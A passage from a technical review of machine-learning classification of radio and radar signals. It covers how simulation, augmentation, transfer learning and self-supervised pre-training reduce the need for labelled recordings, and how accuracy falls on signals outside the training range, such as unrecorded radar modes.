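Developers can rarely record millions of an opponent's signals, and they can't get labels from the opponent. *The Importance of Data in RF Machine Learning* adds that radio researchers lack the crowdsourced labels that companies such as Google and Facebook have helped to provide for images and sound. Developers therefore look for substitutes: simulated signals, altered copies of real recordings, networks trained for another task, and networks pre-trained on unlabelled signals.

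Synthetic data or pre-training can let a classifier reach the same accuracy on the same kinds of signals with fewer labelled recordings. It might also raise accuracy on signals that nobody has recorded, such as those of a wartime reserve mode. Developers can measure the first benefit with an ordinary test set. The second is harder to measure because there are no recordings to test with, so developers must hold back a kind of signal that they do have, train as if they had never seen it, and then test on it.

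### What a simulator has to include

A simulator generates a clean waveform s(t) and then distorts it as a real transmission would. A common model of the received signal is

r(t) = h(t) * [s(t) exp(j(2πΔf t + φ))] + w(t).

Here Δf and φ are the frequency and phase errors between transmitter and receiver, and w is noise. The channel impulse response h, which describes the path, is what a receiver would pick up if the transmitter sent one extremely short pulse. The star stands for convolution, which adds up a delayed and weakened copy of the signal for every echo in h. The program sets s, so the label is always correct and nobody has to add it by hand.

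In *RF Signal Classification with Synthetic Training Data and its Real-World Performance*, Scholl (2022) tested which distortions matter. He built eleven training sets for 20 kinds of shortwave signal, including Morse code, radioteletype and voice. One set contained clean signals, and the others added distortions step by step. Each held 120,000 signals lasting about a third of a second. Scholl trained five networks on each set, averaged their results, and tested them on several hours of real signals from a receiver at Twente University. Most came from different stations, at various times of day and year.

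| Distortion added | Range | Effect on accuracy with real signals |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency error | up to 250 Hz either way | Large gain |
| Phase error | any angle | Almost none |
| Sampling-rate error | up to 1% | Slight gain on strong signals, slight loss on weak ones |
| White noise | SNR of 5 to 25 dB | Gain, even on signals below 5 dB |
| More white noise | SNR of −15 to 25 dB | Further gain, mostly below 5 dB |
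| Impulsive noise, as from lightning | same SNRs | No clear gain |
| Receiver filter | signal bandwidth up to the full band | Large gain on weak signals |
| Fading from changing echoes | three sets of models | Clear gain with any of the three |

Networks trained on clean signals reached just over 40 per cent accuracy, against 5 per cent for guessing. Those trained on the most complete sets reached 95 per cent on strong signals. Random phase probably added little because a frequency error already rotates the phase, by up to 85 full turns in one of these examples.

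This seems to contradict Clark and colleagues, whose networks learned very little from simulated signals that helped them classify the farm recordings. But their simulator left out the path h, which Scholl's included. The tasks also differed. Many of Scholl's signal types have different symbol rates or tone spacings, and a bad path probably hides these differences less than the difference between 16-QAM and 64-QAM. Better noise settings alone did not fix the farm simulation. When Clark and colleagues drew noise and errors from distributions measured at the farm instead of from assumed ranges, average accuracy on recordings rose by a twentieth for three classes and a twelfth for five, but fell by about a twentieth for ten.

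Designers seldom know the exact conditions, so they often draw the settings at random from wide ranges and hope that these include the real conditions. In Scholl's tests, the wider noise range helped mostly with the weak signals that the narrower range had left out, and helped slightly with strong ones. Adding extreme fading to the standard models made hardly any difference. Wide ranges therefore seem to protect against wrong guesses about the signal path with little loss of accuracy. But Scholl randomised only the reception conditions and used the same 20 signal types in training and testing. His result is good evidence that simulation can replace labelled recordings of well-documented signals, but it isn't evidence of how the networks would handle a waveform that the simulator never produced.

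A radar simulator could also randomise the waveform, drawing the PRI, pulse width, bandwidth and modulation from the full range that the radar's job allows, which would increase training coverage. But random draws may seldom produce the settings that confuse the classifier most, whereas training against worst-case signals targets them. The draws are also limited to the kinds of modulation that the designers thought of.

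Public generators have made simulated signals easy to produce in large volumes. *Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification* introduced Sig53, a set of 5 million simulated examples in 53 classes, and TorchSig, an open-source toolkit that can generate new examples during training. *Large Scale Radio Frequency Wideband Signal Detection & Recognition* (2022) then introduced WBSig53, a dataset for training networks to find signals within a wide band as well as classify them. Generating new examples throughout training stops a network from memorising a fixed set, but those examples contain only the signal types and distortions programmed into the generator.

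### Measuring the path at the site

Developers can also measure the path instead of guessing at it. Trudeau, Chun and colleagues, in *Measure Once, Train Often*, transmit a known test signal X at the site, record what arrives as Y, and estimate the channel at each frequency f:

H(f) = Y(f) / X(f).

They then multiply the spectrum of any simulated waveform by H, which has the same effect as convolving the waveform with the path's impulse response. They can therefore use the same set of measurements for every class.

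In an indoor laboratory test by Trudeau and colleagues, a network trained on plain simulated signals classified about 40 per cent of real transmissions correctly. Using one to five channel measurements raised accuracy to between 60 and 70 per cent, and using 100 to 250 raised it to roughly 80 per cent. Over a cable, accuracy levelled off in the low nineties after about 100 measurements. A few measurements helped this much because three basic patterns accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the indoor channel. Ordinary statistical models of fading did much worse at their default settings, but came much closer once the team tuned them to the laboratory. The team also reports a gain of 51 per cent, but describes it both as a rise in accuracy and as the share of lost accuracy recovered, so the accuracies are a better guide.

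The team then added a ninth class, an early form of Wi-Fi, without recording any examples for training. They generated the Wi-Fi waveform, passed it through the stored channel measurements and retrained the network on the result. At an SNR of 30 decibels, the network recognised about 82 per cent of real Wi-Fi transmissions in the same laboratory.

So a classifier can recognise a class it has no recordings of. But Wi-Fi is a published standard, so the team could generate it exactly. They also controlled both ends of the path, whereas a defender would need a transmitter at the opponent's radar site. The test signal must also cover a wider band than any waveform the team wants to simulate, and theirs covered about 18 MHz, which is too narrow for many radar pulses.

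### Altering real recordings

Augmentation can add noise to a recording to lower its SNR, shift its frequency, or resample it as if the receiver had used a different sampling rate. Removing noise is harder, so augmentation won't turn a recording with a 5-decibel SNR into a 10-decibel one. The label must also remain correct after the change. A frequency shift doesn't change a signal's modulation, but it could make one radar's signal look like another's if the two differ mainly in frequency.

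Clark and colleagues made their ten altered copies of each farm recording in two ways. For matched augmentation, they drew the noise, frequency errors and sampling-rate errors from the distributions measured at the farm. For assumed augmentation, they drew them evenly from the ranges they had expected before recording: SNRs of 0 to 20 decibels, frequency errors up to a tenth of the sampling rate, and sampling at two to eight times the minimum rate. The real recordings covered wider ranges of all three. Generating each set of copies took two to four days, while the recordings took four months.

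Clark and colleagues don't state how many recordings augmentation saved, but their fitted curves allow a rough calculation. The fitted totals include both original recordings and their augmented copies. If every recording has all ten copies, it supplies eleven examples, so dividing the totals by eleven gives the number of recordings needed per class for 90 per cent accuracy.

| Classes | Recordings alone | With matched augmentation | With assumed augmentation |
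|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48,000 | 17,000 (2.8 times fewer) | 33,000 (1.4 times fewer) |
| 5 | 2.6 million | 430,000 (6.1 times fewer) | 1.3 million (2.0 times fewer) |
| 10 | 2.0 million | 440,000 (4.5 times fewer) | 740,000 (2.7 times fewer) |

These savings are probably overestimates, because the fits include networks trained with fewer copies per recording, and a network probably learns less from eleven versions of one recording than from eleven more varied examples. Another version of the paper, *Training Data Augmentation for Deep Learning RF Systems* (Clark, Hauser and colleagues, 2021), plots accuracy directly against the number of original recordings. Matched augmentation also performed best there. Augmentation also let networks learn from some sets of recordings that were too small for them to learn anything from otherwise.

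Simpler alterations can also greatly reduce the number of labelled recordings needed. In *Data Augmentation for Deep Learning-based Radio Modulation Classification* (2019), a network trained on an eighth of the data, plus rotated and flipped copies, was more accurate than one trained on all the data without copies. Rotation turns every I/Q point through the same angle, which imitates a different starting phase. The copies add no new kind of signal, so they only reduce the need for labels.

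### Reusing a trained network

Transfer learning adapts a network already trained on one set of signals, the source, to another, the target, so it needs only a small number of labelled target examples. In *An Analysis of RF Transfer Learning Behavior Using Synthetic Data*, Wong, McPherson and Michaels (2022) ran thousands of controlled transfers to find out when this works. They simulated 22 modulations and plain noise. In one series, they divided the SNRs from −10 to 20 decibels into 26 overlapping windows, each 5 decibels wide. They trained a source network on each window with 5,000 examples per class, then adapted it to every other window with 500. As a baseline, they trained a new network from scratch on the same 500 examples per class.

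Networks trained on noisy signals could adapt to cleaner ones, though they didn't always reach the best possible accuracy. Networks trained on clean signals failed on noisy ones. In either direction, transfer beat the baseline only when the source and target windows were close. When they were far apart, training a new network on the 500 target examples would have worked better.

In another series, Wong and colleagues varied the frequency error. Transfer then worked about equally well in both directions and beat the baseline for more pairs of windows. They conclude that a change of equipment, which causes frequency errors, is easier to overcome than a change of environment, which affects noise. This is a broad conclusion to draw from two parameters, because the simulation had no reflections and radios differ in many ways besides frequency. They also cite earlier work in which switching to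 another transmitter and receiver of the same models reduced performance by up to 7 per cent.

Networks trained on only one family of modulations (analogue, frequency-shift, or amplitude and phase) transferred poorly to the other families, while a network trained on a mixture transferred fairly well to each. Transfer was also easier when the new task removed classes than when it added them. A defender should therefore choose a source set at least as varied and noisy as the expected targets. Where transfer helped, retraining only the last layer generally worked as well as retraining the whole network.

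The adapted networks in these experiments had 500 labelled examples of every target class, so the results are evidence about whether transfer can reduce the number of labels needed. In a companion study, *Assessing the Value of Transfer Learning Metrics for RF Domain Adaptation* (2022), the same three researchers forecast accuracy after transfer. They fitted a line relating accuracy to a LEEP or LogME score for known pairs of conditions, then used it to predict accuracy for a new target. Both scores need labelled signals from that target, so developers cannot use these methods to adapt a network to an unrecorded mode or to forecast how well it would do.

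### Learning from unlabelled recordings

A receiver can record signals continuously without anyone identifying them. Self-supervised pre-training uses these recordings by giving a network a task whose answers are already in the data. A foundation model is a network that has been trained this way on a large and varied collection and that developers can adapt to many tasks. *Radio-FM* presents one for radio and cites the need for expensive equipment and expert labelling as a reason for building it.

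Both *Radio-FM* and *RIS-MAE* (2025) use masked reconstruction. Software cuts each recording into short patches and hides some of them at random. RIS-MAE hides a high proportion. A part of the network called the encoder turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, and a decoder uses these lists to fill in the hidden samples. In the usual form, training reduces the average squared error over the hidden patches,

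L = (1/|M|) Σ_{i∈M} ‖x_i − x̂_i‖²,

where M is the set of hidden patches, |M| is their number, x_i is a real patch and x̂_i is the decoder's attempt. To fill the gaps well, the encoder has to find regularities in the signal, such as its symbol rate. It can't predict noise, so very weak recordings teach it little. Developers then replace the decoder with a classification layer and train on the few examples that do have labels.

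Contrastive learning instead trains the encoder to give similar outputs for two views of the same signal, such as two excerpts, and different outputs for different signals. A common loss is

L = −log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(z, z_j)/τ) ].

Here z and z⁺ are the outputs for the two views, and the sum covers z⁺ and the outputs for the other signals. The function sim measures similarity, and a smaller τ makes the loss depend more on the signals that are hardest to separate.

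*Modulation Consistency-based Contrastive Learning for Self-Supervised Automatic Modulation Classification* (2026) presents Mod-CL, a method that uses the fact that a signal's modulation normally stays the same from one part to the next. It was tested on RadioML 2016.10A, a simulated set of 11 modulations at 20 SNRs. With the encoder fixed and only a linear classifier trained on top, accuracy was 51.8 per cent with two labelled examples per modulation at each SNR (40 per modulation in total) and 57.3 per cent with five (100 in total). According to the paper, Mod-CL clearly outperformed the strongest competing method. These averages include signals far too weak to classify, so they understate accuracy on stronger signals.

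The labelled examples and the test signals came from the same simulated set, so these figures measure the saving in labels with no shift between training and test data. *Self-supervised Radio Representation Learning* (2025) has a similar design. It pre-trains a network on a data set without its labels, then trains it on a labelled part of the same set to recognise modulations and estimate the direction of arrival.

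Pre-training could be very useful for signals that a force has recorded but not identified. An archive may contain a rare radar mode that no analyst has labelled, and an encoder trained on the archive will at least have processed it. A reserve mode that an opponent has never used won't be in the archive. The encoder may still represent it well if it resembles familiar signals, as a frequency sweep of unusual length might. But contrastive training also teaches the encoder to ignore differences between two views of the same signal, and one of those differences could be what identifies the new mode. Only a test on kinds of signal withheld from training can show whether the encoder represents new modes well.

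### A few examples of a new radar

Few-shot recognition means learning a new class from a few labelled examples, using many examples from other classes to help. *Online Specific Emitter Identification via Collision-Alleviated Signal Hash* (2025) defines few-shot emitter identification as a task where the new emitters are different from those with many recordings. If there are no examples of the new emitter, the task is zero-shot.

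In one common approach, developers train an encoder f on the familiar emitters and then average its outputs for the K examples of a new one:

c = (1/K) Σ_i f(x_i).

The classifier assigns each later signal to the emitter with the nearest average. Suppose the outputs for a new radar scatter around their true centre with variance σ². The average of K independent examples, c, then has an expected squared error of σ²/K. If all the examples come from one day and one receiver, they may share an offset b. The expected squared error is then b² + σ²/K, and more pulses from that day and receiver reduce only the second term.

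*BladeSEI* (White, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a radar data set with the recordings needed to study this offset. It contains pulses recorded over the air from 12 software-defined radios, on several days and with several receiver channels. Each radio sent a 50-microsecond pulse that swept across 40 MHz and a plain 10-microsecond pulse. The best network's macro-F1 score was above 0.98 at an SNR of 25 decibels but fell towards the level of guessing at 0 decibels. An emitter's F1 score combines the share of its pulses that the network identifies correctly (recall) with the share of pulses assigned to it that it actually sent (precision), and macro-F1 is the average over all emitters.

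The training and test pulses for these first results came from a single channel and session. The results show that a network can tell the radios apart when conditions stay the same, but they do not cover few-shot learning. To test that, the team could train an encoder on ten of the radios, give it five pulses from each of the other two on one day, and test it on pulses from another day.

### When fewer labels don't mean wider coverage

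In the farm study, augmentation that saved labelled recordings did not always help with unfamiliar signals. Clark and colleagues tested their networks on farm recordings and on simulated signals that had none of the farm's path effects. With three classes, matched augmentation gave better accuracy on the simulated signals than recordings alone did. The benefit was smaller with five classes, and with ten it became negligible as accuracy on the recordings rose, even though augmentation can save a larger share of the recordings with ten classes than with three. Assumed augmentation also saved recordings, but it reduced accuracy on the simulated signals, even though those signals had the same assumed ranges of noise and errors.

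This check doesn't measure how badly a classifier would do against a reserve mode, because a simulated version of a known modulation is a much milder change. It does show that needing fewer labels is a poor predictor of accuracy on other signals. In the earlier invented case, 60 per cent of signals in use resemble the training data and accuracy on the rest is 20 per cent. A method that reaches 81 per cent accuracy on familiar signals with a quarter of the recordings leaves reliability at 57 per cent. A simulator that raised accuracy on the unfamiliar signals to 40 per cent would increase reliability to 65 per cent without any new recordings.

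To test whether a simulator can do this, developers could remove every recording of one known radar mode from the training data. Engineers who have never seen that mode would then simulate what a radar with the same job might transmit, and the developers would train the classifier with those simulations and test it on the withheld recordings. Success with several modes would be evidence that the simulations cover more than the recordings do. The evidence would be weaker for a reserve mode, which an opponent may have chosen because defenders are unlikely to think of it.

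## How does accuracy fall when signals lie outside the training range?

However a team combines recordings and simulations, its training data will cover some of the signals an opponent can send and miss others. The effect on operational reliability follows from the earlier formula, R = c A_in + (1 − c) A_out, where A_in is the accuracy on the share c of signals inside the trained region and A_out is the accuracy on the rest.

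Suppose that a fraction c = 0.8 of signals fall inside the training range, and that the classifier's accuracy is 95 per cent on those signals (A_in) and 40 per cent on the rest (A_out). Its reliability is then 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84 per cent, although its accuracy on a test set drawn from the training conditions would be 95 per cent. The shortfall is (1 − c)(A_in − A_out), or 0.2 × 55 = 11 points. Even if the classifier made no errors inside the range, its reliability would be only 88 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent with the same classifier would require raising c to about 0.91.

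The formula assumes a sharp boundary at the edge of the training range, but accuracy probably falls gradually, so A_out averages over signals just past the edge and signals far from it. The formula also treats c as fixed, although an adversary can lower it by choosing what to send.

### Coverage across several parameters

A coverage figure such as 80 per cent usually describes one parameter at a time, so the share of signals covered on every parameter can be much lower. Suppose a radar's operators can vary carrier frequency, PRI, pulse width, bandwidth and power, and the recordings cover 80 per cent of the range of each. If the five settings vary independently and the signals in use are spread evenly over the ranges, 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, of signals have all five settings inside the recorded ranges. The table applies the same accuracies as before, 95 per cent for signals inside and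 40 per cent for those outside.

| Independent parameters | Share of combinations covered | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 84% |
| 2 | 64% | 75% |
| 5 | 33% | 58% |
| 10 | 11% | 46% |

To cover 80 per cent of the combinations of five parameters, a team would need to cover nearly 96 per cent of each range.

This calculation overstates the problem in some ways. Radar settings constrain one another, as the link between PRI and unambiguous range showed, which rules out many combinations. Some parameters may not affect the classifier at all. And of the 67 per cent of signals that fall outside the training range in the five-parameter case, well over half have only one setting out of range, which may reduce accuracy only slightly.

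The estimate is too optimistic in assuming that the recordings contain every combination of the covered values. A team that varies one setting at a time around a standard configuration can cover 80 per cent of each setting's range while recording hardly any combinations. Separate histograms of the five settings would look the same whether or not those combinations were recorded, so developers need to check settings jointly, at least in pairs.

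### Two data sets with the same modulations

A_out has to be measured by experiment. The simplest experiment is to train on one data set and test on another that contains the same classes but comes from a different source. Snoap, Popescu and Spooner (2023) did this in *On Deep Learning Classification of Digitally Modulated Signals Using Raw I/Q Data*. They tested a convolutional network, which slides short filters along the signal, and a residual network, which adds connections that bypass some of its layers. One data set was RadioML 2018, which O'Shea's team produced from simulated and over-the-air signals. The other was a set of 112,000 simulated signals from the CSP Blog, a signal-processing website. Snoap's team cut these into 3.6 million pieces of 1,024 samples to match RadioML. The two sets share six modulations, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 17 per cent.

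The networks trained on RadioML scored about 20 per cent on the CSP Blog signals. Many of those signals were fairly weak, but noise can't be the main reason for the failure, because accuracy stayed flat across the whole range of signal strengths.

The networks did better in the other direction. Their accuracy on RadioML signals was about 20 per cent at low SNR and jumped near 0 decibels, to about 50 per cent for the residual network and 60 per cent for the convolutional one. The residual network still recognised three of the six modulations (BPSK, QPSK and 256-QAM), and the convolutional network also recognised 8-PSK. Both were dependable on some modulations and useless on the rest, and average accuracy does not show which.

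The difference between the two directions probably comes from variety. The CSP Blog signals vary more in symbol rate, pulse shape, power and carrier frequency, so a network trained on them cannot rely on any of these having a fixed value. Networks trained and tested on the CSP Blog signals were slightly less accurate than those trained and tested on the other set, so a developer choosing between the sets by ordinary test accuracy would have picked the one that generalised worse. This is only one comparison, though, and the two sets differ in other ways too.

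### A small shift in carrier frequency

Independent data sets differ in so many respects that it is hard to tell which difference lowered accuracy. The same research group came closer to isolating the cause with two sets that differ mainly in carrier frequency offset, the gap between a signal's centre frequency and the frequency to which the receiver is tuned. In *Using Capsule Networks to Classify Digitally Modulated Signals with Raw I/Q Data*, Latshaw, Popescu and colleagues (2022) used the CSP Blog's 2018 set and a second set from 2022. Each contains 112,000 simulated signals in eight modulations, with 32,768 samples per signal. The offset is at most 0.001 of the sampling rate in the 2018 set and at least 0.01 in the 2022 set.

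A capsule network, which is a convolutional network with a separate branch for each class, reached 93.7 per cent accuracy when trained and tested on separate signals from the 2018 data, and 97.5 per cent with the 2022 data. Accuracy fell to 27.9 per cent when the network trained on 2018 signals was tested on the 2022 signals, and to 26.2 per cent when the one trained on 2022 signals was tested on the 2018 signals. Guessing would give 12.5 per cent.

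Latshaw and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to the offsets or the symbol rates, because both differ between the datasets. The offsets are the more likely cause, because a network trained on the 2022 set failed on the 2018 signals even though its training data covered their full range of symbol lengths. Symbols last from 1 to 23 samples in the 2018 set and from 1 to 29 in the 2022 set.

The change is small by engineering standards. For a receiver taking 20 million samples a second, the limits correspond to frequency offsets of 20 and 200 kilohertz. A 10 GHz transmitter is off by 200 kilohertz if its oscillator is wrong by 20 parts per million, and an operator can deliberately produce the same shift by retuning.

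An offset makes the signal's phase rotate steadily, and the filters in this network's first layer are 22 samples long. Over that length, the phase turns by less than 8 degrees at an offset of 0.001 and by more than 75 degrees at 0.01. A filter that has learned the shape of a signal whose phase barely rotates will match a rotating one poorly, and every later layer depends on the first layer's output.

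Accuracy returned to 94.5 per cent when Latshaw and colleagues trained the network on a mixture of 80,000 signals from each set, with some held out for testing. The network therefore had enough capacity for both kinds of signal, and the earlier failures came from its training data.

### Why networks learn the wrong thing

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the average loss on the training examples,

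R_emp = (1/n) Σ_i L(f(x_i), y_i),

where f(x_i) is the network's output for signal x_i, y_i is the correct class and L is a penalty for error. When the training examples and the signals in use come from the same distribution, a large enough n makes this average a good estimate of the loss in use. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, point out that the estimate breaks down under covariate shift, and that networks trained in this way often pick up spurious features, which separate the classes in the training data but have no stable connection with them.

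In an invented example, radar A sends 1-microsecond pulses and radar B sends 2-microsecond pulses. During the recordings, A transmitted at 9.1 GHz and B at 9.3 GHz. A rule based on pulse width and a rule based on frequency both separate the two perfectly. They give the same training loss, so the loss does not favour the pulse-width rule, which would still work if the radars changed frequency. If the receiver measures frequency more cleanly than pulse width, the classifier may well learn the frequency rule.

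When A moves to 9.4 GHz, the frequency rule assigns it to B. If the network's score for B is 1/(1 + exp(−30(f − 9.2))), with f in GHz, then B's own pulses at 9.3 GHz score 0.95 and A's pulses at 9.4 GHz score 0.998. The score for the wrong class keeps rising as A's frequency increases, which is one reason a threshold on the score is not enough to reject unfamiliar signals.

More recordings from the same campaign would not have helped, because each class would still have had its own frequency. A few recordings of A at 9.3 GHz and B at 9.1 GHz would have shown that the classifier relied on frequency. Developers can look for such accidental correlations by training a simple classifier on quantities that should not matter, such as receiver gain or the time of day. If it can identify the class from those quantities alone, a larger network can too.

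### The same transmitter on another day

Radio fingerprinting is especially exposed to this problem because the differences it relies on are so slight. Let g be the distortion from a transmitter's own flaws, h the channel impulse response and s the intended signal. With noise left out, the receiver picks up

r = h * g(s).

If each transmitter stays in one place while the team records it, each has its own channel h as well as its own hardware flaws g. Reflections from walls and ground are usually much stronger than a slight imbalance between the I and Q channels, so a network can separate the transmitters more easily by their positions than by their flaws. It will do very well on held-out pulses from the same session. If someone has moved a vehicle or an antenna by the next day, h is different and the network can no longer use it to tell the transmitters apart.

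Hardware flaws can also drift. An oscillator's frequency changes with temperature and age, and a change of one part in a million moves a 10 GHz carrier by 10 kHz. If two radios' carriers differ by 5 kHz on Monday, a network may learn to tell them apart by that difference, but by Tuesday the radio that had the higher frequency may have the lower one.

To detect either problem, the team has to hold back whole days for testing. Keeping each recording entirely in training or in testing is not enough if every day contributes recordings to both. The team can also swap the radios between positions. If the network's answers then follow the position rather than the radio, it has learned the path instead of the hardware. The BladeSEI recordings allow the test on withheld days, and the single-session score reported for them should be read as an upper limit on the same network's score a day later.

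### Between trained values and beyond them

A signal that is missing from the training data can still fall within the training range. If a classifier is trained on pulse repetition intervals of 0.8 and 1.2 milliseconds, it must interpolate to classify a signal at 1.0 and extrapolate to classify one at 2.0. Interpolation is usually safer because training examples constrain the network's output on both sides. Beyond the last example, they constrain it on only one side, and the output follows whatever trend the network learned.

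Experiments with noise show how much accuracy can fall when signals lie outside the training range. In *Modulation Pattern Detection Using Complex Convolutions in Deep Learning*, Krzyston, Bhattacharjea and Stark (2020) split RadioML 2016.10A into a low-SNR half (−20 to −2 decibels) and a high-SNR half (0 to 18 decibels). They trained three networks on one half, tested them on the other, and repeated the experiment five times.

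| Training signals | Test signals | Accuracy of the three networks |
|---|---|---|
| All SNRs | All SNRs | 50%, 51%, 54% |
| Weak half | Strong half | 43%, 41%, 47% |
| Strong half | Weak half | 19%, 19%, 18% |

Accuracy in the first row is only slightly higher than in the second, but the test signals differ. The best network exceeded 80 per cent on signals above 2 decibels when trained on all SNRs, but stayed in the forties on the strong half when trained only on weak signals. Its accuracy thus fell by more than 30 points when it had to extrapolate to cleaner signals, even though these are easier to classify. All three networks tended strongly to label other modulations as 64-QAM, perhaps because a dense constellation was the closest match they had learned to a signal that fills the I/Q plane.

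Noise explains most of the low score in the third row. If the best network averaged about 80 per cent on the strong half when trained on everything, it must have averaged about 27 per cent on the weak half to score 54 per cent overall. Training only on strong signals reduced the weak-half score to 18 per cent, a loss of roughly 9 points. The test with the lower accuracy therefore had the smaller extrapolation loss, so a team that looked only at accuracy outside the training range would misjudge which gap in its data to fill. The transfer experiments by Wong and colleagues do not apply here, because their networks had labelled examples from the target conditions and the networks here had none.

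The best of the three networks used complex convolution, which treats I and Q as one complex number rather than two separate channels. This raised accuracy by about 3 points when training covered all SNRs and by 5 to 6 points when the network had to extrapolate to stronger signals. Network design evidently affects extrapolation somewhat, but far less than the training range does.

Widening the training range often takes little extra training when the missing variation is simple. *A light neural network for modulation detection under impairments* (2020) describes a network trained without frequency shifts and tested over a very wide range of them. Retraining on half of the simulated data set, with shifts added, restored good performance at large shifts. This took only a few passes through the data because the network started from its earlier weights. The mixture experiment by Latshaw and colleagues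 supports the same remedy.

Neither experiment shows that the networks interpolate. Latshaw's mixture contains offsets below 0.001 and above 0.01 but none between, and the test signals have the same gap. Across that gap, the rotation along one filter increases from 8 to 75 degrees, which is a lot for a network to interpolate. A test at 0.003 would have shown whether training on both sides of the gap is enough. Until someone runs such a test for a given parameter, developers should space their training examples closely enough that the signal changes little from one value to the next.

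### Features that survive a shift

Tamang and colleagues sort the remedies for covariate shift by what data developers have from the new conditions. Transfer learning needs labelled examples, and domain adaptation needs unlabelled ones. Domain generalisation assumes developers have no such data, as when a defender faces an unrecorded mode. One way to generalise like this is to use features that can be proved to stay the same under the expected change.

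Carrier offset has an unusually clean solution, which is to compare the strengths of the tones that appear when a signal is squared or raised to the fourth power. BPSK sends symbols s that are each +1 or −1, and an offset f₀ makes the received signal s exp(j2πf₀t). Squaring gives s² exp(j2π(2f₀)t), and since s² is always 1, the result is a steady tone at twice the offset. QPSK uses the symbols 1, j, −1 and −j, whose squares are +1 and −1 in equal numbers, so the tone averages away. Their fourth powers are all 1, so raising the signal to the fourth power produces a tone at 4f₀. Retuning the transmitter changes the frequencies of these tones but not their strengths, so a classifier that first finds the tones and then compares only their strengths does not depend on the offset.

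Cyclic cumulants extend this idea. For a product of n copies of the signal, m of them conjugated (with the sign of Q reversed), tones can appear at the frequencies

α = (n − 2m) f₀ ± k/T₀,

where 1/T₀ is the symbol rate and k is a whole number. A cumulant is the average of such a product after subtracting what lower-order averages already explain. For symbols s with an average of zero, the fourth-order cumulant without conjugation is

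C = E[s⁴] − 3(E[s²])²,

where E stands for the average.

Snoap, Popescu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep-Learning-Based Classification of Digitally Modulated Signals Using Capsule Networks and Cyclic Cumulants*, gave a capsule network these quantities instead of I/Q samples. Their software first locates the signal's band, then estimates the symbol rate and the offset and identifies the pattern of tones. It measures the cumulants at up to 11 frequencies for each of the 15 pairs of n and m allowed when n is 2, 4 or 6. After correcting for signal power, it gives the network at most 165 numbers. The table compares the capsule network's results with those of Latshaw's network on the same two data sets.

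| Test signals | Network input | Trained on the same set | Trained on the other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, small offsets | I/Q samples | 93.7% | 26.2% |
| 2018, small offsets | Cyclic cumulants | 92.3% | 91.6% |
| 2022, large offsets | I/Q samples | 97.5% | 27.9% |
| 2022, large offsets | Cyclic cumulants | 92.5% | 93.1% |

Changing the training set lowers the I/Q network's accuracy by almost 70 percentage points but changes the cumulant network's by less than 1 point. On familiar signals, the I/Q network is more accurate by 1.4 points on one set and 5 on the other. By the mixture formula, if unfamiliar signals come from the other set, the I/Q network is more reliable overall only if the share of signals in use with familiar offsets exceeds about 93 per cent for networks trained on the 2022 set, or about 98 per cent for networks trained on the 2018 set.

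A conventional classifier in the same study, which compared the measured cumulants with their theoretical values and needed no training, scored 82.0 per cent on both sets. Because it had no training range, it could not lose accuracy outside one. The network's extra 10 points or so came from learning how measured cumulants scatter around their theoretical values.

Most of the remaining errors occur because C is nearly the same size for 64-QAM and 256-QAM. For symbols scaled to unit power, the magnitude of C is 1.00 for QPSK, 0.68 for 16-QAM, 0.62 for 64-QAM and 0.60 for 256-QAM, so a slightly noisy estimate can confuse the last two. When the network trained on 2022 signals classified the 2018 set, its accuracy exceeded 99 per cent on all five modulations outside the QAM family and reached 97.5 per cent on 16-QAM, but was only 74 per cent on 256-QAM and 62 per cent on 64-QAM.

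These features are immune to an offset, but other changes can still ruin them. Snoap and colleagues acknowledge that reflections affect classifiers based on cumulants, and they leave tests with random multipath to future work. Suppose a reflection as strong as the direct signal arrives exactly one symbol late. The receiver then gets the sum of two neighbouring symbols, and once that sum is rescaled to unit power, C is half its original value. For QPSK, C drops from 1.00 to 0.50, which is closer to the value for 256-QAM than to the original QPSK value.

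The method is also slow and needs long signals. Each test signal had 32,768 samples, which would last 1.6 milliseconds at 20 million samples a second. Computing the features on a laptop took 0.10 seconds for an 8-PSK signal and 0.18 seconds for BPSK, about 60 to 110 times as long as the signal itself. Faster hardware would shorten the computation, but a brief transmission would still have too few samples for a steady average.

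Simpler features can be similarly immune to carrier offset. An offset adds the same amount to every phase difference between successive samples, so a histogram of those differences shifts without changing shape, apart from wrapping around at 360 degrees. *Automatic Modulation Classification via Green Machine Learning* (2026) lists histograms and spectra among its features and describes them as potentially less sensitive to carrier offset. For weak signals, it recommends cyclostationary features, which include cyclic cumulants.

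Snoap and colleagues suspect that networks don't discover such features from I/Q samples because most radio networks copy the structure of image-recognition networks. An object in an image occupies part of the picture, whereas a modulation such as BPSK is a statistical property of the whole sequence. Measuring it requires multiplying samples together, which convolutional layers do poorly. The researchers speculate that no amount of training will make such a network generalise well, and that its structure has to change. They also argue that no data set could be large enough, because offset and symbol rate can take infinitely many values.

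The second argument is weaker than it sounds when only one parameter varies. Training across the whole range then looks feasible, because a receiver's bandwidth limits the offset and a network that interpolates doesn't need every value. Latshaw's mixture is some evidence for this. When five or ten parameters vary together, the training data cover a smaller share of the combinations. This makes the case for built-in immunity much stronger, because the training data don't have to cover parameters that a feature cancels.

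### Radars in unseen modes

When a radar changes mode, several of its parameters change at once. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual PRI-Assisted Radar Signal Sorting With a Dual-Path Network*, simulated this for a network that sorts pulses by emitter. They generated 200,000 pulses for each mode of up to 12 radars and randomly dropped a tenth to simulate missed pulses. In the first data set, training included every mode. In the second, training included only each radar's first mode, and the test contained modes absent from training. This is covariate shift, because the network classifies pulses by radar rather than by mode.

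Every version of the proposed method sorted pulses less accurately in the second data set than in the first. Two standard networks that had done well in the first, including one designed to follow sequences of pulses, lost a great deal of accuracy in the second.

Wu's network has two paths. One processes a series of consecutive pulses and can learn timing patterns, while the other classifies each pulse separately and combines the answers by vote. Used alone, the sequence path was 7 per cent more accurate than the single-pulse path on familiar modes but 1 per cent less accurate on unseen ones. Timing patterns are largely specific to the mode, so their advantage vanished when the mode changed, while some properties of individual pulses carried over.

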